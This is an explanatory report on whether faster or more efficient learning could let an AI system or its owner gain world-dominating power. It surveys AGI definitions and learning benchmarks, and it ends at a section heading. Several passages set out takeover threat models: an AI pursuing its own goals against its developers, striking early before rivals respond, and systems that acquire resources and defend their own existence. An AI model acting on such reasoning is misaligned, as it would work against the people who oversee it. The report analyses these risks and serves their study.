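# Whether superior learning ability would give AI systems a decisive strategic advantage

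## What do "learning ability" and "decisive strategic advantage" mean?

In writing on artificial intelligence (AI), a decisive strategic advantage is one large enough for its holder to take control of the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about what might follow if machines exceeded human intelligence. Some writers on AI risk think that superior learning could produce such an advantage. They reason that a system that acquires any skill faster or better than people do could acquire whatever skills a conflict demands, such as breaking into computer networks or designing weapons, and so overpower every rival. Others reply that power also comes from numbers, resources, institutions, time and physical experiment, and that rivals learn too. Much depends on what "learning" covers and how large an advantage must be to count as decisive.

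### Skill and the ability to acquire it

Imagine two foreigners living in Lisbon. One came twelve years ago, took four years to become fluent in Portuguese and now speaks it perfectly. The other arrived in January without a word of Portuguese and could handle most conversations by June. The long-time resident has more skill, but the newcomer seems to have more learning ability. If both moved to Helsinki, the newcomer would probably get by in Finnish first.

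In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) bases his definition of intelligence on this difference. He defines it as how efficiently a system acquires skills, after allowing for the range of tasks, how unfamiliar they are, what the system already knew and how much experience it had. He argues that skill is good evidence of learning ability in people, because nobody is born knowing chess and anyone who plays it well must have learned to. A chess program's strength, by contrast, is evidence only of its programmers' intelligence. Developers can also give a system almost any level of skill by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited practice data, so a machine that can beat every human at some task may still be a poor learner.

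The idea that intelligence is the ability to learn is older than AI. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) quotes H. Woodrow's description of intelligence as "the capacity to acquire capacity", and notes that people more often call children gifted for learning fast than for knowing a lot. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) documents that researchers still disagree over whether the right test of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human breadth of ability, is performance or skill acquisition.

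Learning ability includes how quickly a system gains new skills or knowledge from experience, how broad a range of them it can learn, and how little data or experience it needs to reach a given level of skill, which is called sample efficiency. A system can be strong in one of these and weak in another. For example, a program that needs ten million practice games to master a board game, but plays them all overnight, learns quickly but has very poor sample efficiency. That hardly matters when practice takes almost no time or resources, but it could matter more than anything else when every trial is a laboratory experiment or a real battle.

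### When an AI system can learn

The AI systems at the centre of the debate are large language models, neural networks that produce text and computer code. A neural network consists of many simple connected units, and each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. The weights start out random. Training repeatedly adjusts them until the network's outputs become useful, as *Teaching AI to learn*, from the news outlet Transformer, explains. Developers usually train the model on a very large body of text first, then refine it using narrower material and human judgements of its answers. Both steps take large amounts of data and computing power.

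After training a model, developers usually freeze its weights. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes the sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. A user may correct a coding assistant a hundred times without changing its weights. Developers may collect such corrections and use them to train the next version, but the model in use stays the same.

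A model can learn from the text it is given even though its weights are fixed. If a user pastes in the rules of an invented notation and a few worked examples, the model can often then use the notation correctly. This is called in-context learning, and OpenAI's GPT-3 first demonstrated it in 2020. It works immediately and requires no training, but it is limited by the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Transformer puts the window of Google's older Gemini 1.5 Pro at roughly 2 million tokens (words or pieces of words), or about 25 novels. When a new session starts with an empty window, the model loses whatever it learned in the previous one.

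Saved memory partly makes up for this. The system writes notes on what worked and what failed, stores them outside the model and loads the relevant ones into its context when a similar task comes up. Transformer compares this to the film *Memento*, whose hero cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. The method can work well. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent (a model that carries out tasks by taking actions) stored verdicts on its past work and corrections to it. Running on the model Mistral Large, it succeeded on a single try 2.6 times as often as a version that could only look things up in a fixed collection of documents. But notes can also mislead the system. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) gives the example of an agent that learns a repair rule from one type of programming error and then, through a shared memory, applies it to errors of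 another type.

The remaining option is to keep changing the weights after release. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material tends to overwrite what the network learned before. Some developers update the weights anyway. In *Real-time RL for Composer*, the software company Cursor describes using reinforcement learning (RL, or training by reward) to retrain its coding model on live users' reactions, which typically arrive within an hour of a suggested edit. Cursor had to change the reward when monitoring found an unwanted shift in the model's behaviour.

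*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compares learning through the context with learning through weight updates. The researchers gave a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, 109 tasks in four settings: a code repository, a suite of apps, a simulated laboratory and a database. The tasks in each setting came one after another, and they scored the model on each task before it could learn from it, so any gain had to come from earlier tasks. The model succeeded 28.8% of the time without adaptation, 49.4% with the best variant that put its past attempts in the context, and 51.6% with reinforcement learning on the weights added. Most of the improvement therefore needed no change to the weights. Models that relied on past attempts often skipped inspecting and checking the task at hand, however, and reinforcement learning partly restored those steps. The conditions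 favored learning, because each stream of tasks stayed in one setting and an automatic grader gave prompt, reliable feedback on every attempt, which few opponents in a conflict would provide.

Continual learning means improving through a sequence of experiences after deployment while keeping earlier skills. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative reserves the term for changes to the weights, because harmful lessons are much harder to remove from weights than from a file of notes. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, however, applies it to agents whose weights never change. The broader usage is better for asking who would win a contest, since a rival has the same problem wherever the system stores its lessons.

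### Decisive and major strategic advantage

Bostrom defines an AI as having a decisive strategic advantage when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable [it] to achieve complete world domination". Winning a war or becoming the richest actor on earth would not be enough. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an encyclopedia entry on the effective altruism site EA Forum, adds that domination may be much harder to achieve than destruction or the threat of it, because the holder might have to be safe from future attacks as well as existing ones.

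The definition leaves open whether the holder would use its advantage, which Bostrom treated as a separate question. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* requires an actor to have both the ability and the plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own. The same weapon can therefore give a decisive advantage to one actor but not to another. For example, a terrorist group with immunity to a pathogen that would kill 99% of humanity might be willing to use it, but no democracy would consider it. Pimpale's definition also allows for an advantage gained without violence, through a treaty with strong penalties that puts advanced AI under the joint control of a few countries.

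Kaj Sotala, a researcher on AI risk, defines a major strategic advantage as one "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society" (*Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, 2018). A catastrophe here means serious damage to human well-being on a global scale and ten million or more deaths. Sotala thought world domination, the threshold for a decisive advantage, was the wrong threshold for some purposes, because an AI could wreck civilisation and perish in the attempt without ever having held such an advantage. A major advantage may not require unusual intelligence, since, as he points out, anyone with authority over a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war. An AI could also gain one by being strong in one or two fields, such as biological warfare, cyberwarfare or social manipulation, while remaining mediocre in the rest.

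Both terms compare the holder with everyone else. The EA Forum entry notes that a technology able to dominate the world of the year 1000 might not suffice today. Sotala makes the same point about defence, since how much skill in biological warfare counts as dangerous depends on how well the world can protect itself. For a few years after 1945, only the United States had the atomic bomb. In an online reading group on Bostrom's book, which Katja Grace (2014) led in *Superintelligence 7*, one participant suggested that an American attack in that period might have won control of the world. Another doubted it, since the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. Any such advantage was gone by the late 1950s, when American bombs were no weaker but the Soviet Union could answer them with its own. Similarly, a system that learns ten times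 faster than any human gives its owner no lead over a rival with a similar system.

### Who would hold the advantage

People use these terms to discuss two different fears. One is that an AI system will pursue its own goals against the wishes of the people who built it. The other is that a state, a company or a smaller group will use an obedient AI system to dominate everyone else. In *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues sort expert opinion into three camps, two of which correspond to these fears. Adherents of the dominance doctrine expect the first actor to build superintelligent AI to gain a decisive advantage and keep the system under control. Adherents of the extinction doctrine largely agree about the power of such systems but expect humanity to lose control of them. A third camp expects AI to take over many human jobs without letting any one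 actor prevail over the rest. Whether superior learning ability brings overwhelming power matters to both of the first two camps.

American security writing mostly concerns advantages held by states. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence will give "a decisive economic and military advantage" and that China remains a serious competitor for it. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, told a US Senate subcommittee more cautiously that AGI "might" bring a first-mover advantage through the sudden appearance of a "wonder weapon". His colleagues at the research organisation RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the belief that the first to reach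 AGI will gain a lasting lead is itself dangerous, because it gives states a reason to race for AGI.

What learning would have to accomplish depends on who would hold the advantage. A great power already has an army, an industrial base and a government that people obey, so a better learner need only add to them. An AI acting for itself starts with none of these, and its own developers are among its opponents. Pimpale observes that a state can often get its way by displaying a weapon, whereas a laboratory or an individual would have to keep one secret until they used it, or the state would step in. It can also be unclear who holds the advantage. Sotala imagines an AI that officially only advises a corporation, but whose advice has been right so often that nobody will risk their job by going against it.

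### The four premises

To get from superior learning to world domination, whoever the holder is, the argument needs four premises:

1. The AI system learns better than its rivals, including rivals who have AI of their own.
2. Its learning yields the skills that matter in conflict.
3. Its lead lasts.
4. The system, or whoever controls it, can turn those skills into power before others respond.

The argument fails if any one of its premises is false. If each had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all of them are true would be about 41%. They are not really independent, since a system that is very good at learning might also be good at protecting its lead, so the true figure could be higher. Refuting the argument would not show that AI can never gain a decisive advantage, because a slow learner that came out of training with enormous skill, or in enormous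 numbers, might still gain one. Sotala's weaker threshold also requires weaker premises, since a system could do catastrophic harm with a brief lead in a single field.

Several of the standard objections Pimpale collects concern the last two premises. The leader's secrets may leak, and if AI progress takes months or years instead of days, several projects may advance together with none far ahead. A new weapon may need a lot of power and costly experiments, may have to be integrated into existing armed forces, and may not work when someone tries it. The victim may still be able to retaliate.

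A small group's size is also an obstacle. In Grace's reading group, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said that a project with a billion-dollar budget would still be smaller than the world's militaries if its productivity rose a thousandfold, and would have only a modest fraction of world output if it rose ten-thousandfold. He made an exception for very fast changes that take the world by surprise. If AI research suddenly became the most important resource, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90%.

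Christiano's exception makes timing central to the thesis. The initial lead can be temporary, but its holder must convert skill into power before the lead ends and before rivals organise a response. A holder that expects to run out of time may act before its odds are good. Sotala argues that if two AI systems could each win given enough time to prepare, each has reason to move early, even with a slim chance of success, because waiting gives the other the opportunity to strike first.

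## How much do definitions of artificial general intelligence depend on learning?

Companies and governments usually discuss advanced AI in terms of AGI rather than learning ability. Few definitions of AGI require a system to learn better than people do, and some do not require it to learn at all. The arrival of AGI therefore would not necessarily support the first premise of the argument, that the system learns better than its rivals.

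The earliest definitions of artificial general intelligence required some learning. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems that rival the human brain and can acquire general knowledge and reason with it. Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, coined it again in 2001 for a book that Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin published in 2007. Their definition included learning to solve problems the system knew nothing about when it was created.

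Later definitions diverged. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts them by whether the AI must be able to do tasks from the outset or only to learn them, and by whether those tasks are all possible ones, all those humans can do, or only the important ones.

### Definitions that test learning

The AI researcher Pei Wang defines intelligence as an agent's ability to adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. The condition about resources excludes some very capable machines, such as a computer that plays chess perfectly by searching every possible game, without adapting to anything. Legg and Marcus Hutter quoted Wang's definition in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) and rejected the condition as "either superfluous, or wrong", because they thought only performance across a wide range of environments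 matters. Wang's condition describes most conflicts, since both sides lack information and time. But a rival with enough computing power to do without much adaptation would be just as dangerous, even if it didn't meet his definition.

Chollet turned his idea of efficient skill acquisition into a formula. Slightly simplified, a system's intelligence over a chosen set of tasks is:

I = average over tasks of [ ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD ÷ (P + E) ]

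The terms are as follows:

- θ is the level of skill the tester demands at a task, and ω is the importance the tester gives to that task.
- C is a curriculum, meaning one possible course of practice, and p(C) is its probability. The sum includes only curricula that bring the system up to the required level, so a system that gets there only some of the time loses marks.
- GD is generalisation difficulty, or how much of what the task demands is missing from the practice material. If an exam merely repeats the practice questions, GD is close to zero and memorising the answers earns almost nothing.
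- P stands for priors, or how much of the solution the system already contained before it began to practise.
- E is experience, or how much relevant new information the system took in while practising.

If two systems reach the same skill at an equally difficult task, but one needed half as much prior knowledge and experience combined, that one scores twice as high on the task. Chollet notes that a system able to do a task from the start scores poorly on it, however well it performs. The formula uses the lengths of the shortest possible computer programs, which nobody can calculate in general, so it can guide the design of tests but can't serve as one. Chollet built one such test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles designed to require only knowledge close to what humans are born with.

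ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs these tests, has changed its definition of AGI. An older version, in *ARC-AGI*, describes a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans. By September 2026, in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the definition had become the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The new wording makes breadth explicit, so a system that learned languages as easily as a child but could never learn to plan a journey might have satisfied the old definition but would fail the new one.

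Legg and Hutter's own definition does not mention learning. They describe intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and express it as a sum over every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in that environment, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so an environment whose program is ten bits longer counts 1/1,024 as much. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) explains that this weighting favours agents that follow Occam's razor by preferring simple explanations.

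The formula rewards learning because the agent does not know in advance which environment it is in. It may be facing a maze, a card game or a market, and no fixed routine does well in all of them. The agent has to work out the rules from what it observes and adjust its behaviour. Legg and Hutter stated this requirement explicitly in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*. Speed counts too, since any reward the agent misses while learning lowers V. The measure is purely theoretical, however, and the agent that scores highest on it, Hutter's AIXI, is an idealised one that no real computer could run.

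Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, gives an extreme version of the learning-based definition, in which an agent is general if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn. By this definition, humans are not general, and AGI is the same thing as superintelligence. He concludes that the debate over how fast AI would go from human level to far beyond it "resolves to hard takeoff, from definitions". But defining AGI this way only means that a system doesn't count as AGI until it is already the best possible learner, and it cannot settle how quickly a real system will improve.

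Goldfeder and colleagues, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, agree that humans are not general but would rather drop the term AGI. They point out that Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, plays poorly by the standard of ordinary computer programs. They argue that people seem general to themselves because they cannot perceive what they are unable to learn. They propose replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which they define as a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks outside the human range. They would measure it by how quickly the system acquires new skills.

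Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that this argument confuses general with universal intelligence. They argue that the brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a small fraction of all possible problems. The reply is the stronger point in a contest, because an opponent will not wait for the other side to learn.

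Chollet's formula, however, measures how efficiently a system uses information, regardless of how long it takes, so a system that learned from three examples could score well even if it took a year to process them. A program that needs millions of practice games but plays them all overnight would do well on Goldfeder and colleagues' measure, which is based on speed, and badly on Chollet's.

### Definitions that test performance

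OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system whose skills were all fixed at release could qualify. Learning matters only as far as the work requires it, as when a new employee needs months to learn how an office runs. Goldfeder and colleagues object that nobody could fully test whether a system meets this definition, because the list of tasks to check keeps growing. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) cite press reports that OpenAI and Microsoft considered an even more commercial definition, an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. They reply that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent.

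Google DeepMind's framework, set out in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), replaces the single threshold with a grid that rates systems by performance and by whether they are narrow or general. A "competent" system matches at least the median skilled adult, an "expert" one the 90th percentile and a "virtuoso" one the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, is a narrow virtuoso. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), the most general systems had reached only the "emerging" level, below "competent", as of 2024.

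The first of the framework's six principles, as the Montreal AI Ethics Institute lists them, is to focus on capabilities, not processes. The framework treats learning as a capability. Its description of a general system, reproduced in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), covers a wide range of non-physical tasks, "including metacognitive tasks like learning new skills". The framework does not make clear whether a system must be able to learn to count as general, or whether learning is just one task among many, in which case a system could fail at it and still meet the standard on most tasks.

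Hendrycks and colleagues quantify how much learning counts towards AGI. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as a well-educated adult's, and test for it with tasks adapted from human intelligence tests. They assess ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total, based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which classifies mental abilities using a century of such tests. Three resemble school subjects: mathematics, literacy and knowledge of the world. Three concern memory: holding information in mind briefly, storing new information for the long term, and recalling it later. The other four are solving unfamiliar problems, handling images, handling sound, and doing simple mental tasks quickly.

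OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 earned full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing. Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information from recent experience. Most office workers would manage the tasks in this category, such as summarising the ending of a draft novel they read the day before, or formatting a balance sheet to a standard agreed earlier in the week. Newer models have since overtaken both, so the scores are now mainly useful for illustrating how the definition works.

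Since storage is worth only a tenth of the total, a system could score 90% without being able to retain anything new. Hendrycks and colleagues warn of this "amnesia" and recommend reporting all ten scores alongside the total. Their critics object to how the total is calculated. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that a system unable to carry anything over from one session to the next deserves to count as generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that averaging assumes great skill in one ability can make up for the complete absence of another. That assumption holds for some tasks but not others. An AI system could break into a computer network in an afternoon without any lasting memory, but it could hardly run a six-month campaign against defenders who changed their methods every week.

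Google DeepMind's newer framework, by Burnell and colleagues, treats learning as one of ten mental faculties, alongside perception, attention, memory, reasoning and others. Learning here includes learning by watching, by practice, and from reward and punishment. Testers would give an AI system and a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education the same unpublished tasks, then report what share of the people the system beat on each faculty. Burnell and colleagues do not combine the results into a single score. They think a serious weakness in any one faculty would probably leave a system unable to do some things that most people can do. They also acknowledge that good tests of learning are still largely missing.

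The two frameworks differ on whether a system can use workarounds for missing memory. Hendrycks and colleagues think very long context windows and document searches mask the lack of real memory. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its tools, and judge it by what it achieves rather than how. Their approach suits the question of who would win a conflict, because the answer depends only on what the systems can achieve.

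### How the definitions rank two systems

Suppose the economy consists of 1,500 equally valuable tasks. System A can do 1,000 of them and will never learn another. System B can do ten, but it learns a new one every day and can learn any of the 1,500 that quickly. Each system outperforms people at every task it can do. B overtakes A on day 991, and after three years it can do 1,105 tasks.

| Definition | At the start | After three years |
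|---|---|---|
| Wang | B ahead | B ahead |
| Chollet | B ahead | B ahead |
| ARC Prize | B ahead | B ahead |
| Legg and Hutter | B probably ahead | B probably ahead |
| Goldfeder and colleagues | B ahead | B ahead |
| OpenAI's charter | Only A qualifies | Both qualify |
| Morris and colleagues | A ahead, if learning is just one task among many | B ahead |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A ahead, with up to 90% | B ahead, with up to 100% |
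| Burnell and colleagues | A ahead on most faculties, B on learning | B ahead on learning, about level on the rest |

The definitions based on learning favour B from the first day, when it can do almost nothing. But B counts as AGI for ARC Prize only if it learns as efficiently as people do, and "one task a day" doesn't specify how much practice each day involves. Chollet's measure also requires new tasks for every test. If testers returned after three years and used tasks B had already mastered, that knowledge would count as priors and lower B's score.

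Legg and Hutter's measure tests the agent in each environment separately. B therefore loses only about a day's reward in any environment it can learn, while A earns nothing outside its thousand. A could still score higher if its thousand were the simplest environments, because the measure gives those most of the weight.

A qualifies as AGI under OpenAI's charter immediately, because it can do two-thirds of the economy's tasks, and B qualifies just over two years later. A would stop qualifying if 600 new tasks appeared and none of the old ones vanished, because it could then do fewer than half of all tasks.

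The rankings also leave out how much work each system gets done. If each system does every task it knows once a day, A completes 1,095,000 tasks over the three years and B about 611,000. B's running total does not pass A's until well into the sixth year, so the better learner could lose a war in the second year despite its better long-term prospects.

### The "AGI era" dispute

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". According to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026), he said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. News outlets disagreed about how official this was. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reported that the company thought Astra likely marks the beginning of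 AGI, while *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, and one founder thinks AGI is here* (Horne, 2026) reported that OpenAI was not officially calling Astra AGI.

An earlier agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft made AGI a contractual trigger, so the label once had legal consequences. In a report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026), Brockman said this was no longer so and described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler took this to mean that AGI had become a marketing term. *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (Information Age, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently used almost the same words.

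Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed with Brockman that AGI had arrived. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales disagreed. He told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra matched all human cognitive capabilities, and that he was confident someone would find something trivial that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objected to the definitions themselves. She argued that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, and that "smarter than humans" does not specify which humans or at what.

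Much of this disagreement is about which test to use. Brockman stressed how fast Astra operates a computer, which is evidence about performance at work. He also publicised its score of 99.9%, in one of two set-ups, on ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning in unfamiliar games. Walsh's standard was the full breadth of human thought, and he noted that ARC-AGI-3 covers only part of it. ARC Prize called the result meaningful progress but said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. The score is real evidence of learning ability but weak evidence that Astra meets the definition in OpenAI's charter, which concerns paid work.

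People can judge Astra against any given definition of AGI, provided they name the definition and use a test that fits it. Johnson concluded that nobody can judge whether Astra is AGI because the term has no stable definition, but that is true only when no definition is specified.

### Why AGI would not settle who wins

None of these definitions compares a system with its rivals. Most compare it with people, usually people working without AI. A system that only just met ARC Prize's definition would learn only as efficiently as a human. It might still have an edge because its owner could run thousands of copies, but that edge wouldn't come from superior learning.

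A system can also be dangerous without being AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of strategically important AI that could come before or after AGI, including systems that can engineer pandemic pathogens, conduct cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or acquire resources and defend their own existence. Yampolskiy requires AGI to have broad abilities, but he thinks superiority in a few strategic fields would be enough to make an AI dangerous. This is close to Sotala's idea of a major strategic advantage.

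The definitions by Chollet and by Goldfeder and colleagues are the most relevant to the premise that an AI system learns better than its rivals, because together they measure how much experience a system needs and how long it takes to learn. Among the recent proposals, only Goldfeder and colleagues' definition requires adaptation beyond the human level. Testing the premise would still require comparing the system with its actual opponent, including any AI that opponent uses, instead of with a human benchmark.

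The performance definitions bear more on the last premise, about turning skill into power. A system that met the definition in OpenAI's charter could in principle staff factories' offices, laboratories and military planning departments, so its owner would gain resources even if the system never learned anything more. The owner would still have to put the system to use. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* notes that a general technology transforms a society only if it also keeps improving, spreads throughout the economy and leads to inventions that build on it.

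## How well do AI systems learn new things today?

Most tests of AI measure what a system can already do. Since early 2026, researchers have released several that measure learning, by giving a system something unfamiliar and recording how quickly or how far it improves. The best models now work out the rules of a simple new game in fewer moves than most people need. They improve less reliably over a series of related tasks, and these tests are too short to show how the models would do over months in the same job.

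### Games without instructions

In March 2026, ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of small computer games designed to be unlike any the player has met before. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a cell. Nobody explains what the controls do or how to win. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the test, each game has at least six levels. The first is so easy that pressing keys at random sometimes solves it, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far. The designers left out words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so players need only very basic knowledge, such as how objects move and collide. People can solve every game, usually within a few minutes.

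The score depends on how many actions the player takes. According to Zeng, Wang and colleagues in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, a system earns 100% if it completes every level at least as efficiently as a baseline set by people playing for the first time. If the baseline for a level is 30 actions, a system that finishes in 25 gets full marks and one that takes 90 loses some. Each action supplies one piece of experience, so the score measures sample efficiency. It doesn't measure speed, because the game pauses while the system thinks and reasoning between moves doesn't lower the score.

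When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the leading models all scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard test software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between steps. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% and 100% in the same two set-ups, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) also reports that it was the first model to reach 100%.

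ARC Prize noticed that Astra wrote out the rules of each game as short logical statements and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state of play. That looks like learning, but a high score can also come from practice on similar puzzles before the test. ARC Prize believes this happened, deliberately or not, with its first two tests. While solving a puzzle from one of them, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched numbers to colours, although the prompt did not specify which number stood for which colour.

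Memorisation is less likely to explain Astra's result, because ARC Prize scored it on games outside the public set and designed every game to differ from the others. Training on other invented games could still have taught Astra general strategies for exploring such games. Those strategies would count as prior knowledge in Chollet's formula, which would make Astra a less efficient learner than its score implies.

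### Why the same model scored 62.7% and 99.9%

Astra's weights were the same in both tests. The difference came from the harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a harness as the software around a model that controls its tools, its context and what it remembers between requests. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. The other one keeps the model's private reasoning from earlier moves and replaces older material with a condensed version when the history grows too long (compaction).

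Suppose a player presses a key because they suspect that it rotates a wall, and the wall rotates. The player has confirmed a rule, but if they later remember only the key press and the new picture, they have to work out again what they were testing. Notes can preserve the reason only if the player realises at the time that it will matter.

OpenAI had identified this problem in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). At the time, the test software discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and added compaction. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026).

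More thinking can partly make up for missing memory. With the standard harness, Astra's score rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum. With its reasoning preserved, it scored at least 98% at both settings, and the best run cost about $19,000 instead of $26,000. Google's Gemini 4 Argon showed a similar gap, scoring 49.8% with the standard harness and 97.5% with its reasoning preserved. But Faisal reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 81.2% with the standard harness, the highest score of any model using it, so some models do much better than others with notes alone.

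A harness can also include instructions for how to learn. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a computer program, check the program against everything they had seen so far, and use it to plan their moves. Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 together reached 99% on the public games without any change to their weights. That figure is somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the second model to rerun games that scored below 80 and kept the better result.

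These results show that a model with fixed weights can learn new rules very efficiently if it can remember its reasoning. However, the standard harness carries a model's notes only from level to level within a single game. The scores therefore don't show whether a model that had already played fifty games would learn the next one faster.

### Learning from one task to the next

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, June 2026) tests whether experience of earlier tasks helps AI agents with later ones. It gives agents sequences of problems in six domains. The problems in each sequence share a hidden structure that an agent can discover only by working through them.

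| Domain | Problems | What the agent can discover |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 19 | How a body of code is organised |
| Radio monitoring | 90 | Which transmitters exist, including those now silent |
| Medical studies | 20 | How patient survival varies across studies that define their terms differently |
| Database queries | 40 | What obscure table and column names mean |
| Poker | 120 | The weaknesses of an opponent with a fixed strategy |
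| Sales forecasting | 12 | How sales grow at each store |

In the database task, for example, the agent answers questions about product reviews. A column called "vrf" records whether a purchase was verified, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. Halfway through, the researchers rename the tables and reformat the columns, so the agent has to notice that some of what it learned is now wrong.

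A strong model might score well on these tasks without learning anything, so the researchers also run each system without memory, starting afresh on every problem. The gain is the system's reward with memory minus its reward without. In the database task, the reward is the share of a 15-query budget that the agent saves. If an agent needs 12 queries when it starts afresh and 6 when it remembers earlier questions, its rewards are 0.2 and 0.6, and its gain is 0.4. To compare tasks, the researchers divide the gain by the most the system could have gained. If the highest possible reward is 1, this agent could have gained 0.8, so its normalised gain is 0.5. A better model that scored 0.7 without memory and 0.73 with it would earn a higher reward, but its normalised gain would be 0.1.

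The highest average gain on the current leaderboard of Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* is 0.241, about a quarter of the possible improvement. Two systems running Claude Sonnet 4.6 share that score, and one of them simply keeps the whole history of the task in its context. Special memory software did no better. GPT-5.4 gained 0.224 with Mem0, a program that extracts and retrieves memories automatically, but only 0.077 with ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons and cost the most to run. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 0.036 with the full history in its context. The leaderboard has no model newer than Opus 4.7, from April 2026, so it cannot show whether Astra's skill at games carries over to these tasks.

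Asawa and colleagues found that agents relied too heavily on their most recent observations and too little on older ones that still applied. The agents also clung to early beliefs that feedback had shown to be wrong. The top system learned quickly in sales forecasting, where memory was improving its results by the third problem. In poker, its results over 120 hands were almost the same with and without memory, even though its opponent never changed strategy. That is a bad sign for learning in conflict, where an opponent's habits are among the main things to learn, although newer models may do better.

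### Practice at a card game

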